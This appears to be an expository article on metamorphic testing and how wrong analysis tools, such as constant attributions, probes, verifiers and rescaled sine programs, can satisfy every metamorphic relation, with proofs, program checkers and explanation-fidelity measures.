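# Wrong analysis tools that satisfy every metamorphic relation

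## Metamorphic relations and the analysis tools they test

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as a correct program's would. The method began in the late 1990s with small search and numerical programs. Testers have since applied it to compilers, search engines and bioinformatics software, and to tools that analyse other systems, including debuggers, security scanners, and methods for finding out what a neural network relies on.

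A program can satisfy every relation in such a test and still be wrong. It may return the same answer for every input, or distort its results in the same way on every run, so that its outputs are consistent with one another but incorrect. With most software, somebody eventually checks the output against the real world, but an analysis tool is often its user's only view of the system under analysis, so a consistent error can persist.

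### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is a way of telling whether a program's output is right, and often it is just a table of expected values. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one is impractical. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate it with a sine program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12), a value that few people could confirm offhand. A second sine program could be used to check the value, but many programs have no second implementation to compare against. For a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map, the direct check is to list every possible route and compare the lengths, but Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

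The problem is worse for analysis tools, because people use them to find out what they would need to know to check the output. A bank that knew which of an applicant's details its credit model relied on would not need a tool to find out. Researchers can build artificial cases with answers they know in advance. These known-answer checks are useful, but they cover only the artificial cases. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) notes that most existing measures of whether an explanation matches a model need either correct explanations for comparison or synthetic data, and that real-world settings offer neither. A wrong output also may not look wrong. *Interactive Metamorphic Testing of Debuggers* (Tolksdorf, Lehmann and Pradel, 2019) describes a faulty debugger that leads a developer to believe that a piece of code never runs when it does.

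### Relations between runs

A metamorphic relation is a required relation between a program's outputs on two or more related inputs, which a tester can check without knowing any correct output. Chen and colleagues define it formally in their 2018 review. Let f be the function that the program should compute. A metamorphic relation R is a necessary property of f, meaning one that follows logically from what f is, over a sequence of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with n ≥ 2, and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The tester picks some of the inputs, called source inputs, by any method, including random choice. R determines how to construct the others, called follow-up inputs. The tester then replaces f with the actual program P and checks whether R still holds.

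The usual example of a metamorphic relation is sin(π − x) = sin x, or sin(180° − x) = sin x in degrees. Chen, Kuo and colleagues worked through a numerical case in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (2004). A program returns 0.8415 for 57.3°, and without an oracle nobody can tell whether that is right. The follow-up input is 180° − 57.3° = 122.7°, for which the program returns 0.8402. The two outputs should be equal but differ, so the program is faulty. The second output is the wrong one, though the comparison alone does not show this.

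Metamorphic relations do not have to be equalities. For instance, adding a keyword to a search should not increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues show that Google satisfies this relation in one example, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". A follow-up input can also depend on an earlier output. If a program finds that the shortest route from a to b runs through c, then the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the shortest distance from a to b. The rule that sin x lies between −1 and 1 is not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns a single input.

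Most relations that testers apply to analysis tools are invariances or equivariances. An invariance requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a given way, while an equivariance requires the output to change in a corresponding way. A program that solves a system of linear equations Ax = b must satisfy both kinds. Swapping two rows of A, along with the matching entries of b, only reorders the equations, so the solution must not change. Swapping two columns of A renames two of the unknowns, so the corresponding two entries of the solution must be swapped.

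Both swaps appear in *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the technical report that introduced the method. It proposed building new tests from the ones a program passes, on the working assumption that the program still contained an error. Testers usually set passed tests aside as uninformative. One of the report's examples is a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly places 25 sixth. The follow-up tests look for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which should come fifth and seventh. The program finds neither, because a bug makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half of the range.

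Segura and colleagues point to earlier work that used mathematical identities to check numerical programs, and credit the 1998 report with extending this to relations of any type, including inequalities and subsets. The report drew on computer scientist Manuel Blum's program checkers, which are separate programs that verify another program's output.

### What a violation proves and what a pass leaves open

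The relation holds for f, so it would also hold for P if P computed f correctly on every input in the test. If the relation fails, that proves, without an oracle, that P is wrong on at least one of those inputs.

A program can pass and still be wrong. Call all the programs that satisfy a given set of relations the passing set, and call a wrong program in that set a degenerate solution. At most, a pass shows that a program belongs to the passing set, and it doesn't prove even that, because the tester tries only some of the inputs. For some programs, Chen and colleagues could prove that a relation holds for every input by running the program on symbols instead of numbers. Their example is a program that finds the median of three numbers, whose output must not depend on the order of the numbers. Two identities are enough to cover all six orderings. But a program that returned the largest of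 the three numbers would also satisfy both identities on every input, just as a program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy the sine relation.

In their 2004 paper, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method, wrote that a metamorphic relation, being a necessary property, "may not be sufficient for program correctness", and that all testing methods share this limitation. In the 2018 review, Chen and colleagues added that testers can hardly ever collect all the relations that a function satisfies, and that even a complete collection might not be equivalent to an oracle.

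A violation proves a tool wrong only if every correct tool must satisfy the relation. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, observe that testers usually guess, mine or crowd-source their relations, so the validity of a relation is uncertain. They study optimisation models that a language model writes from a verbal description of a problem, such as planning production with limited capacity. An existing test for these models cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the optimum moves by less than 5%. This can flag a correct model, because another, tighter limit may already decide the optimum. When Li and Hai reimplemented the test, it flagged 54.9% of the correct models they tried. Their own relations, each of which they prove from optimisation theory, flagged none of the same models. They never treat a pass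 as proof that a model is correct.

### Attributions, probes and verifiers

An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map. If the classifier treats all positions alike, moving the object in a picture to the right should move the heat map with it, which is an example of equivariance.

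A model small enough to work out by hand shows what a correct attribution looks like. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with a third feature x₃ that the model ignores. Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. If the baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 4. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3, changing x₂ adds 1, and changing x₃ adds nothing, whatever the values of the other features. The correct attribution is therefore (3, 1, 0). If a tester swaps the first and third features in both the model and the input, the model becomes x₂ + 3x₃ and the attribution must become (0, 1, 3). The tester can make the same swap in a network with millions of weights and check that the scores switch places, even though nobody knows the correct scores.

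A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. To build a truth probe, a researcher feeds a language model many statements, records the activations for each, and fits a classifier that maps them to a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The oracle problem has two parts here. Nobody knows whether some statements are true, and even when people do know, they cannot look up whether the model represents the statement as true. A natural invariance is that rewording a statement should not change its score, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" should score the same.

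A verifier takes a program or a neural network together with a property, and answers "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". For an image classifier, the property might be that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a given picture alters the label. The verifier is sound if everything it reports as verified is true. A "falsified" answer is easy to check when it comes with a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, because anyone can run the network on it. A "verified" answer allows no such quick check, so an oracle is most needed there. One metamorphic relation is that renumbering the neurons within a hidden layer, along with their connections, must not switch the answer between "verified" and "falsified", because the network still computes the same function. A switch to "unknown" is not necessarily a fault, since the verifier may have run out of time. *SoundnessBench* (2024),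 a collection of test networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers using known answers rather than metamorphic relations.

### Faults that the method has found in analysis tools

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the debugger in Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome. A debugger's input consists of a program and a series of actions, such as setting a breakpoint (where execution should pause) or stepping through the code. They altered both in ways that should change the debugger's behaviour only in specific respects. Adding a breakpoint, for example, should not change the order in which the program executes its statements. The right alteration depends on what happens during the session, so their method chose each one, and worked out the change to expect, while the debugger was running. It found eight previously unknown bugs,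 all of which the developers confirmed. Only 51% of its alarms were real. The rest were false, which can only happen when a premise of the proof has failed, either in the relation or in the way the test applied it. At that rate, somebody has to inspect every alarm by hand.

Metamorphic testing of methods that explain neural networks began with images. Spieker and colleagues describe an earlier approach for object detection models, which inserts or removes objects in a picture or manipulates the background, then examines how the explanation changes. They tested SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, on models that predict house prices and wine quality. One of their five relations is that shifting the feature with the highest score should move the prediction more than shifting the feature with the lowest score by the same amount. Both methods violated this relation in 6% of cases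 on house prices, while on wine quality SHAP violated it in 26% and LIME in 20%. Another relation is that shifting a feature with a score near zero should not change the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance, because such a feature should not matter to the model. Between 26% and 33% of these features violated it.

Spieker and colleagues warn that a violation does not necessarily mean that the attribution method has failed. For example, let g(x) = 5·min(x₁, 1) + x₂, with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The first feature contributes 5 and the second contributes 1, so the correct attribution is (5, 1). But the first term is already at its maximum, so raising x₁ further does not change the output, while raising x₂ by the same amount does. This means the correct attribution violates the relation about highest and lowest scores. The violation rates for SHAP and LIME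 may therefore include both errors in the methods and cases where the relation itself does not hold, and the two cannot be told apart from the rates alone.

Faults are easier to pin down in tools whose developers can confirm them. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, tested six static security analysers, which search source code for vulnerabilities without running it. They used three relations: an edit that preserves the program's meaning must leave the list of warnings unchanged, repairing a vulnerability must not add warnings, and planting one must not remove any warnings. A language model wrote the edited programs, and the researchers ran these to filter out edits that had not worked as intended. The tests found 66 distinct faults, 32 of which developers have confirmed or fixed. One was in LockBud, an analyser for the programming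 language Rust, which had correctly warned that a program used a piece of memory after releasing it. The language model repaired the program, and a separate tool that monitors programs as they run did not detect the error, but LockBud still reported it. Its developers confirmed the fault within a day.

Zhang and colleagues define the repair relation as requiring the warnings after the repair to be a subset of the warnings before. An analyser that returned the old list unchanged would satisfy this definition, because every list is a subset of itself. The listing of their algorithm instead requires a strict subset, meaning at least one warning must disappear, and that version does catch an analyser whose report never changes.

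## Which programs pass a given set of relations

Nobody can list all the wrong security analysers that would pass a given set of relations. For simple mathematical functions, though, one can describe the wrong programs that pass, and sometimes prove that there are none.

### Passing sets and characterising sets

A tester can combine relations with known-answer checks. The passing set then contains only the programs that satisfy every relation and check on all inputs. Programs with the same outputs count as one function, even if their code differs. The correct function f is always in the passing set, and adding a relation either removes some wrong functions or leaves the set unchanged. If only f remains, the relations and checks form a characterising set for f.

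A table of the correct output for every input would be a characterising set, but a tester who had such a table would not need relations. Testers want a short characterising set that includes very few known answers. The minimum number of known answers depends on the form of the relations.

### Why zero passes so often

Many relations are linear with no constant term, meaning that they require a weighted sum of outputs to equal zero: a₁f(x₁) + … + aₙf(xₙ) = 0. Oddness, f(−x) = −f(x), is one example because it can be written as f(x) + f(−x) = 0.

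A function that always returns zero satisfies any relation of this form, because every term is zero. If f satisfies the relation, so does c·f for any number c, because the sum is zero and multiplying it by c leaves it zero. If two functions satisfy the relation, so does their sum. However many such relations a tester adds, the zero function and every multiple of the correct function will still pass.

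The invariances and swaps from the previous section have this form. An attribution tool that scores every feature zero passes the test that swaps two features, and so does one that doubles every correct score. Inequalities can have the same weakness. A search engine that returns no results for any query satisfies the relation that adding a keyword never increases the number of results.

Linear relations without a constant term can determine a function's value at some inputs, but that value must be zero, because the zero function satisfies every such relation. Oddness, for instance, forces f(0) = 0.

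A new relation helps only if it constrains something that the others leave free. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) shows this with small linear networks that learn positions for entities from facts about how they are related. In one experiment, the facts did not determine whether a step of type z equals a step of type x followed by one of type y. Networks that kept training on the same facts got between 2.6% and 10.9% of the withheld cases right, depending on their depth. With one extra fact that joined the two ends of a known path, the shallowest networks got 77.4% right and the deeper ones got 100%.

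### Narrowing down the sine function

The sine function is odd, repeats every 2π, and satisfies the reflection relation f(π − x) = f(x). All three relations are linear and have no constant term, so programs that compute 0, 2 sin x or −sin x pass. A program that computes sin 3x also passes, because sin(3π − 3x) = sin 3x.

Of the three relations, periodicity is redundant because it follows from the other two. Putting −x into the reflection relation gives f(π + x) = f(−x), which is −f(x) by oddness. Adding π to the input therefore flips the sign of the output, and adding π again flips it back, so the function repeats every 2π. Checking periodicity as well may catch a fault that the chosen test inputs missed, but it doesn't rule out any program that satisfies the other two relations on every input.

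A very large set of programs remains. Oddness and reflection link every angle to one angle between 0 and π/2, but the only value they fix in that range is f(0) = 0. Sine routines commonly reduce an angle to a small interval, apply a formula there, and use the symmetries to get the final answer. If the formula is wrong, the symmetries copy the error to every other angle, and the program passes.

A nonlinear relation can rule out most rescalings. The triple-angle formula gives f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³. For the function c sin x, the left side is 3c sin x − 4c sin³x and the right side is 3c sin x − 4c³ sin³x. They agree for all x only if c = c³, so c must be 0, 1 or −1. The formula therefore rules out 2 sin x, but 0 and −sin x still satisfy it. So does sin 3x, because the formula holds for every angle, including 3x.

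The known answer f(π/2) = 1 rules out those three functions, whose values at π/2 are 0, −1 and −1. But sin 5x passes, since 5π/2 is π/2 plus a full turn. A second known answer at π/6 would not rule it out, because sin(5π/6) = 1/2, which equals sin(π/6). One at π/4 would rule out sin 5x, but sin 9x is correct at both π/2 and π/4.

A wrong program can also pass longer lists of this kind. If every angle in the list is a whole multiple of π/N, then sin((2N + 1)x) equals sin x at all of them, because multiplying such an angle by 2N + 1 adds a whole number of turns. For example, a program that computes sin 25x would match a complete table of sines at 15° intervals.

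Adding the bound |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| rules out sin 5x. Sine satisfies the bound because its slope is always between −1 and 1. The function sin 5x violates it, rising from 0 to about 0.48 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, where the bound allows a rise of only 0.1. A tester has to choose pairs of inputs that lie close together. The values of sin 5x never differ by more than 2, so a pair of inputs more than 2 apart cannot reveal the fault.

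### Four checks that leave only sine

Sine is the only function f on the real numbers that is odd and satisfies the triple-angle relation, the bound and f(π/2) = 1. This can be proved by writing f(x) as the sine of some angle θ(x) and showing that θ(x) must be x.

Start near zero. Oddness gives f(0) = 0, so the bound with y = 0 gives |f(x)| ≤ |x|. For |x| ≤ 1, let θ(x) be the angle between −π/2 and π/2 whose sine is f(x). Now suppose that |x| ≤ 1/3. Then f(x) lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so θ(x) lies between −π/6 and π/6, and 3θ(x) lies between −π/2 and π/2. The triple-angle relation gives

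sin θ(3x) = f(3x) = 3 sin θ(x) − 4 sin³θ(x) = sin(3θ(x)).

No two angles between −π/2 and π/2 have the same sine, so θ(3x) = 3θ(x).

To extend θ to all real numbers, we divide any larger x by 3 until its absolute value is at most 1. If that takes k divisions, we define θ(x) = 3ᵏθ(x/3ᵏ). An extra division would give the same result, because θ(3x) = 3θ(x) near zero. Applying the triple-angle relation k times then shows that f(x) = sin θ(x) for every x.

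Many functions still fit, because tripling connects x only with 3x, 9x and so on, which leaves the values of θ between 1/3 and 1 almost free. The bound removes this freedom. For any x and y, the outputs of f at x/3ᵏ and y/3ᵏ differ by at most |x − y|/3ᵏ. Close to zero, an angle and its sine are nearly equal, so the angles θ(x/3ᵏ) and θ(y/3ᵏ) differ by at most this amount times a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. Multiplying by 3ᵏ and letting k grow gives |θ(x) − θ(y)| ≤ |x − y|.

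Since θ(0) = 0, the angle θ(π/2) lies between −π/2 and π/2. The known answer gives sin θ(π/2) = 1, so θ(π/2) = π/2. Because θ can never rise faster than x, it cannot exceed x between 0 and π/2, and if it fell below x it could not reach π/2 by x = π/2. So θ(x) = x throughout that range. Tripling extends this to all positive x, and oddness extends it to negative x. Therefore f(x) = sin x.

All four checks are needed. Dropping oddness lets sin |x| pass, dropping the triple-angle relation lets the straight line 2x/π pass, dropping the bound lets sin 5x pass, and dropping the known answer lets both sin(x/2) and the zero function pass. Reflection and periodicity are unnecessary because they follow from these four.

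### Testing at random points

The proof requires the relations to hold at every input, but a tester can try only some. In the early 1990s, Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) developed a theory of what random trials can establish, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Its basic case is a function that satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) on a finite set of inputs where addition wraps around, like minutes on a clock. On a clock with m positions, the functions that satisfy this relation, called linear functions, are f(x) = cx, one for each c from 0 to m − 1.

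The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. Over many repetitions, the share of failures estimates how far the program is from linear. If every linear function disagrees with the program on at least a share d of inputs, the test fails with probability at least 2d/9, the original error bound reported by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. A program that fails 1% of the time must therefore agree with some linear function on at least 95.5% of inputs. For functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, they proved that the failure rate is at least d, so a 1% failure rate would mean agreement on at least 99% of inputs.

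The number of trials needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A program with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass 300 independent trials in a row less than 5% of the time, whether it is tested on a clock with sixty positions or one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Checking that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) on random inputs shows that a program is close to a linear function only if the check rarely fails. Bellare and colleagues describe a function, due to Don Coppersmith, that rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3, in arithmetic modulo a multiple of 3. It disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of the inputs, yet it passes about 78% of trials. It fails only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens in 2/9 of trials. For example, 4 and 7 round to 3 and 6, which add up to 9, but their sum, 11, rounds to 12, so the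 test fails. With 4 and 8, the rounding errors cancel and the test passes.

Coppersmith also analyzed why a low failure rate is informative, and Magniez outlines the argument in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*. For a program P, let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y. If P were exactly linear, every y would give the same value. If P rarely fails the linearity test, nearly every y gives the same value, and it follows that g is exactly linear and equals P on most inputs.

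The same vote can repair the program. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, takes a program that is right on at least four fifths of inputs. To find f(x), the method picks a random x₁, runs the program on x₁ and x − x₁, and adds the results. Each input is random on its own, although the two always add up to x, so both outputs are right at least three fifths of the time. After enough repetitions, the most common sum is almost certainly f(x), even if the program is always wrong at x itself.

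Correction matters because random tests miss rare errors. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) examines a chip whose division algorithm used a table with five missing entries. The chip made about one error in every 40 billion divisions of random single-precision numbers. A few thousand random tests would almost certainly have found no errors, and would have correctly shown that the chip was right on nearly all inputs.

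### Fixing which linear function

Passing the addition test shows that a program is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that should return x mod R, the remainder after dividing x by R, passes the test even if it always returns 0 or always returns 2x mod R.

A wrong program can still pass if the only added check is a single known answer, f(1) = 1. For example, a program that returns 1 for the input 1 and 0 for everything else gives the known answer, and it fails the addition test only when one of the three inputs is 1. Warmbrand describes a better check, the neighbour test, which picks a random z and requires the output for z + 1 to be one more than the output for z. This uses the known value to constrain the output at every input. The program that returns 0 almost everywhere fails this test almost every time, and one that returns 2x mod R fails because its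 output goes up in steps of 2.

Warmbrand gives a complete procedure for testing multiplication modulo R. It uses about 6,900 addition tests and 192 neighbour tests, and rejects the program if more than 1/144 of the addition tests or more than a quarter of the neighbour tests fail. With these numbers of tests, the procedure has at least a 99% chance of passing any program that is wrong on no more than 1/864 of inputs, and at least a 99% chance of rejecting any that is wrong on 1/16 or more. It gives no guarantee for programs with error rates between those limits.

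Ordinary multiplication needs no neighbour test because its relation includes a correction term of known size, which fixes the scale of the output. The test adds x₁ and x₂ modulo 2ⁿ but leaves the products as ordinary whole numbers, so whenever the sum of the inputs wraps around, the relation adds back the missing y·2ⁿ. With a modulus of 8 and y = 5, the inputs 6 and 7 add up to 13, which wraps to 5. Their products, 30 and 35, sum to 65, which equals 5 × 5 plus the correction of 5 × 8 = 40. A program that always returns 0 fails because 0 + 0 is not 0 + 40. A program that doubles every product fails because it would need a correction of 80.

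### Other equations, and tolerance for rounding

*On the robustness of functional equations* (Rubinfeld, 1994) examines the same question for other equations. As Magniez explains, an equation is robust if any program that satisfies it for most random points is close to a function that satisfies it everywhere. A tester can then draw conclusions about a whole function from a sample, but robustness does not reduce the number of exact solutions, and the program may compute any of them.

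A constant function, for example, can exactly satisfy a nonlinear equation. In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues study functions from bit strings to single bits with f(x AND y) = f(x) AND f(y). A program that always returns 0 or always returns 1 satisfies this equation. Their theorem about functions that nearly satisfy the equation therefore has to allow for functions close to a constant.

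Software can now find such equations automatically. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions and Program Properties*, built a tool called Bitween that runs a program at random points and fits equations to the outputs. From 15 samples it found an equation for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function common in neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

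Every function of the form 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜˣ) satisfies the equation, whatever the number c. To see this, let q(x) = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)), which is the odds if σ(x) is a probability. The equation then reduces to q(x + r) = q(x)q(r), which holds for q(x) = eᶜˣ. With c = 2 the curve is too steep, and with c = 0 the program returns 1/2 for every input. One known value at a nonzero input, such as σ(1) ≈ 0.731, is enough to distinguish the sigmoid from the other functions of this form.

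Another risk is that, if a program is wrong, a tool that learns equations from its outputs may learn one that describes the error, and the program will then pass. Erata and colleagues checked by hand that the true sigmoid satisfies their equation, which requires a definition of the sigmoid that does not come from the program.

Rounding causes further trouble, because a program that works with decimals can satisfy an equation only approximately. Suppose a tester checks f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and accepts errors of up to 2% of the larger input. Magniez gives a function that exploits this kind of tolerance. Adapted to a program that should return x, it becomes P(x) = x + 0.01·x·log₂(|x| + 1), which passes for every pair of inputs. Its answer is 1% too high at x = 1 and about 20% too high at one million, and the relative error grows without limit.

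Magniez's remedy is to multiply a small x by a power of two until it is at least half as large as the largest number in the range of interest, and to check f(2ᵏx + y) = 2ᵏf(x) + f(y). This also multiplies the errors in small outputs, so the test can detect them. If the tolerance is a fraction θ of the enlarged input and a fraction δ < 1/512 of the tests fail, the program is within 137θ|x| of a linear function on all but a fraction 32δ of the inputs. With θ at 1%, the permitted error is larger than |x|, so the guarantee is useful only with a much tighter tolerance.

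*Trigonometric Functional Equations* (Jung, 2011) surveys a stronger property of the trigonometric addition rules called superstability, which means that a function that satisfies the equation up to a fixed error either satisfies it exactly or is bounded. This does not help someone testing a sine program, because sine is bounded anyway.

### Program checkers

A self-tester evaluates a program as a whole, but a user may care only about its output on one input. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops program checkers for this case. A checker runs after the program, on the same input, and can also run the program on other inputs. It then either accepts the output or declares the program faulty. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must almost always accept. If the output on the current input is wrong, it must almost always declare the program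 faulty. If that output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, either result is allowed.

A checker can test a program that decides whether two networks of linked nodes are the same apart from the numbering of the nodes. If the program answers "different" for networks A and B, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, renumbers its nodes at random to get a network C, and runs the program on A and C. If A and B really are different, a correct program answers "same" exactly when C came from A. If A and B are the same, C looks the same whichever way the coin fell, so the program can match the coin only by luck. The chance of matching twenty tosses in a row is less than one in a million. If the program instead answers "same" for A and B, the checker uses further runs of the program to match up the nodes one at a time, and then compares the links directly.

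The checker relies on an invariance, since renumbering does not change whether two networks are the same. A program that always answers "different" satisfies that invariance. The checker catches this program by making its own known-answer checks, in which it compares the program's answers with the result of the coin toss.

In their 1998 report, Chen and colleagues noted that a checker is supposed to take less time than the program it checks, and that it may not be able to confirm within that time that an output is definitely correct. Their example is sorting. A checker can quickly confirm that a list is in order, but a program that returned 1, 2, 3 for every input of three numbers would pass that check. Confirming with certainty that the output contains the same numbers as the input takes about as long as sorting them, although a randomised check can give high confidence sooner. Warmbrand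 explains that the time limit is there to ensure that the checker does something other than compute f again, because a second implementation may well repeat the first one's mistake.

### What the guarantees assume

The random addition test assumes that each output depends only on the current input. A program that stores earlier queries and answers could return anything for x and y, then recognise x + y and return the sum of those two answers. It would pass every time without computing any linear function. Shuffling the three queries would not prevent this, because any two of the answers determine the third. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) deals with programs that adapt to earlier queries. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) studies linearity testing when an adversary can alter the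 function's values during the test.

Other checks work even against a program with a memory. In the network example, a record of every earlier question does not reveal the result of the next coin toss. The proof makes no assumption about how the program works or what mistakes it makes. The definition of a checker in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) likewise requires its conditions to hold for every program and every input. Testers of ordinary software rarely have such a proof. They choose relations that catch the faults they expect, and an unexpected fault may satisfy all of them.

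All of these guarantees also need a definition of f, because nobody can state them without one. The proof for sine compares the passing functions with sine, the neighbour test uses the fact that 1 mod R is 1, and a checker must reject an answer that differs from f(x). A definition does not always make a checker possible. According to *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015), a yes-or-no problem can have a checker only if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have proofs that a computer could verify in exponential time, and some precisely defined problems do not meet that condition.

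A verifier checks a claim that is either true or false, such as "no small change to this picture alters the label", and some verifiers can also supply a proof for another program to check. Attribution is less clearly defined. Suppose a model returns x₁x₂, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, which suggests the attribution (1, 1). Adding either feature alone to the baseline changes nothing, which suggests (0, 0). Splitting the total change equally gives (½, ½). All three treat the two features alike, and none is known to be right because people have not agreed on what "contributed" means. Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output would select (½, ½), and some researchers have proposed sets of such rules that only one attribution method satisfies. A user who means something else by "contributed" can still reject those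 rules.

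## Tools that return a constant or the same answer for every model

Under any definition of "contributed", the correct attribution depends on the model. A tool that returns the same scores for every model is therefore wrong, yet it can satisfy many invariances.

### Which constants pass

An invariance has the form T(g(x)) = T(x), where T(x) is the tool's output for the input x, and g is a transformation such as rewording a sentence. If the tool returns the same value for every input, the two sides are equal for any g, so adding more invariances cannot rule out such a tool. For example, a truth probe that gives every statement a score of 0.5 passes all rewording tests, and a verifier that always answers "unknown" never gives contradictory answers.

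Equivariance is stricter. It requires T(g(x)) = g′(T(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. A tool that always returns c therefore passes only if g′(c) = c. Suppose g shifts an image one pixel to the right, and pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A tool that returns the same heat map for every image then passes only if each row of the map has a single value, so horizontal stripes pass. Adding a test with a downward shift leaves only maps with a single value everywhere. In the three-feature model from the first section, a test that swaps the first and third features lets through every constant of the form (a, b, a). Adding a test that swaps the first and second leaves only (a, a, a).

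Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned both definitions into scores. They measure how similar T(g(x)) is to the output each definition requires and average over many transformations. A perfect score is 1. For attributions they use cosine similarity, which ignores overall size, so a uniform heat map with any nonzero value gets exactly 1. Gradient SHAP, an established attribution method, got less than 1 because it compares the input with random baselines. To guarantee equivariance, the baseline must stay the same under every transformation, and a constant output has to meet the same condition. Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that averaging a tool's outputs over all the transformations makes any explanation invariant, whether or not it is right.

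Some tools respond to the input but not to the model. An edge detector highlights sharp transitions in an image. Its map shifts when the image does, so it passes the shift test without using the model. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), which examines tools that explain malware classifiers, notes that an edge detector would get very high scores for stability and robustness. So would a tool that returned a few hand-picked features unrelated to the prediction.

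### Max-sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, studied one measure that a constant explanation satisfies perfectly and another that can reject it. The first, max-sensitivity, measures how much a tool's scores can change when the input changes slightly, and lower is better. It is the largest value of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x, where Φ(f, x) is the list of scores that the tool gives for model f at input x. A constant explanation always has a max-sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible value.

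Infidelity measures whether the scores predict what the model does. The tester draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the predicted change in the output with the actual one:

infidelity = average of (I·Φ(f, x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I·Φ(f, x) is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score, so the scores are effects per unit of change. They equal the attributions when every feature moves from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0).

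Suppose each perturbation resets one feature, chosen at random, to zero. Running the model shows that its output falls by 3, 1 or 0, depending on the feature. The correct attribution, (3, 1, 0), predicts all three results, so its infidelity is zero. A constant explanation (c, c, c) predicts a fall of c every time, and its infidelity is

[(c − 3)² + (c − 1)² + c²] / 3.

No value of c makes this zero. Scoring every feature zero gives 3.33, and the best constant, c = 4/3, gives 1.56.

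Infidelity can reject constants because the tester runs the model that the tool is supposed to explain. The tester can measure the change f(x) − f(x − I) without the tool, so each perturbation checks a weighted sum of the scores against a known answer, even when nobody knows what the individual scores should be.

However, the perturbations have to vary. If the tester always resets all three features together, the constant's infidelity is (3c − 4)², which is zero at c = 4/3. Yeh and colleagues prove that with one fixed perturbation from the input to the baseline, zero infidelity is equivalent to completeness, so any scores that add up to 4 pass here. Testing a second input, (2, 1, 1), would expose a tool that always returned 4/3, but not one that calculated the total change for each input and divided it evenly among the features. The output at (2, 1, 1) is 7, while the prediction from scores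 of 4/3 is only 5.33.

When features interact, there may be no explanation with zero infidelity. For the model x₁x₂ with input (1, 1), resetting the first feature, the second or both lowers the output by 1. For zero infidelity, the scores a and b would have to satisfy a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 1, which is impossible. If the three perturbations are equally likely, the scores (⅔, ⅔) have the lowest infidelity, and they match none of the three candidate attributions in the previous section. Other probabilities would give other answers, so the tester's choice of perturbations partly determines what "contributed" means.

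Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues averaged the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel, over noisy copies of the image. This reduced both max-sensitivity (lower is more stable), from 0.86 to 0.23, and infidelity (lower is more faithful), from 4.12 to 1.84. But on photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) also had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), so a ranking by stability alone would have put it last.

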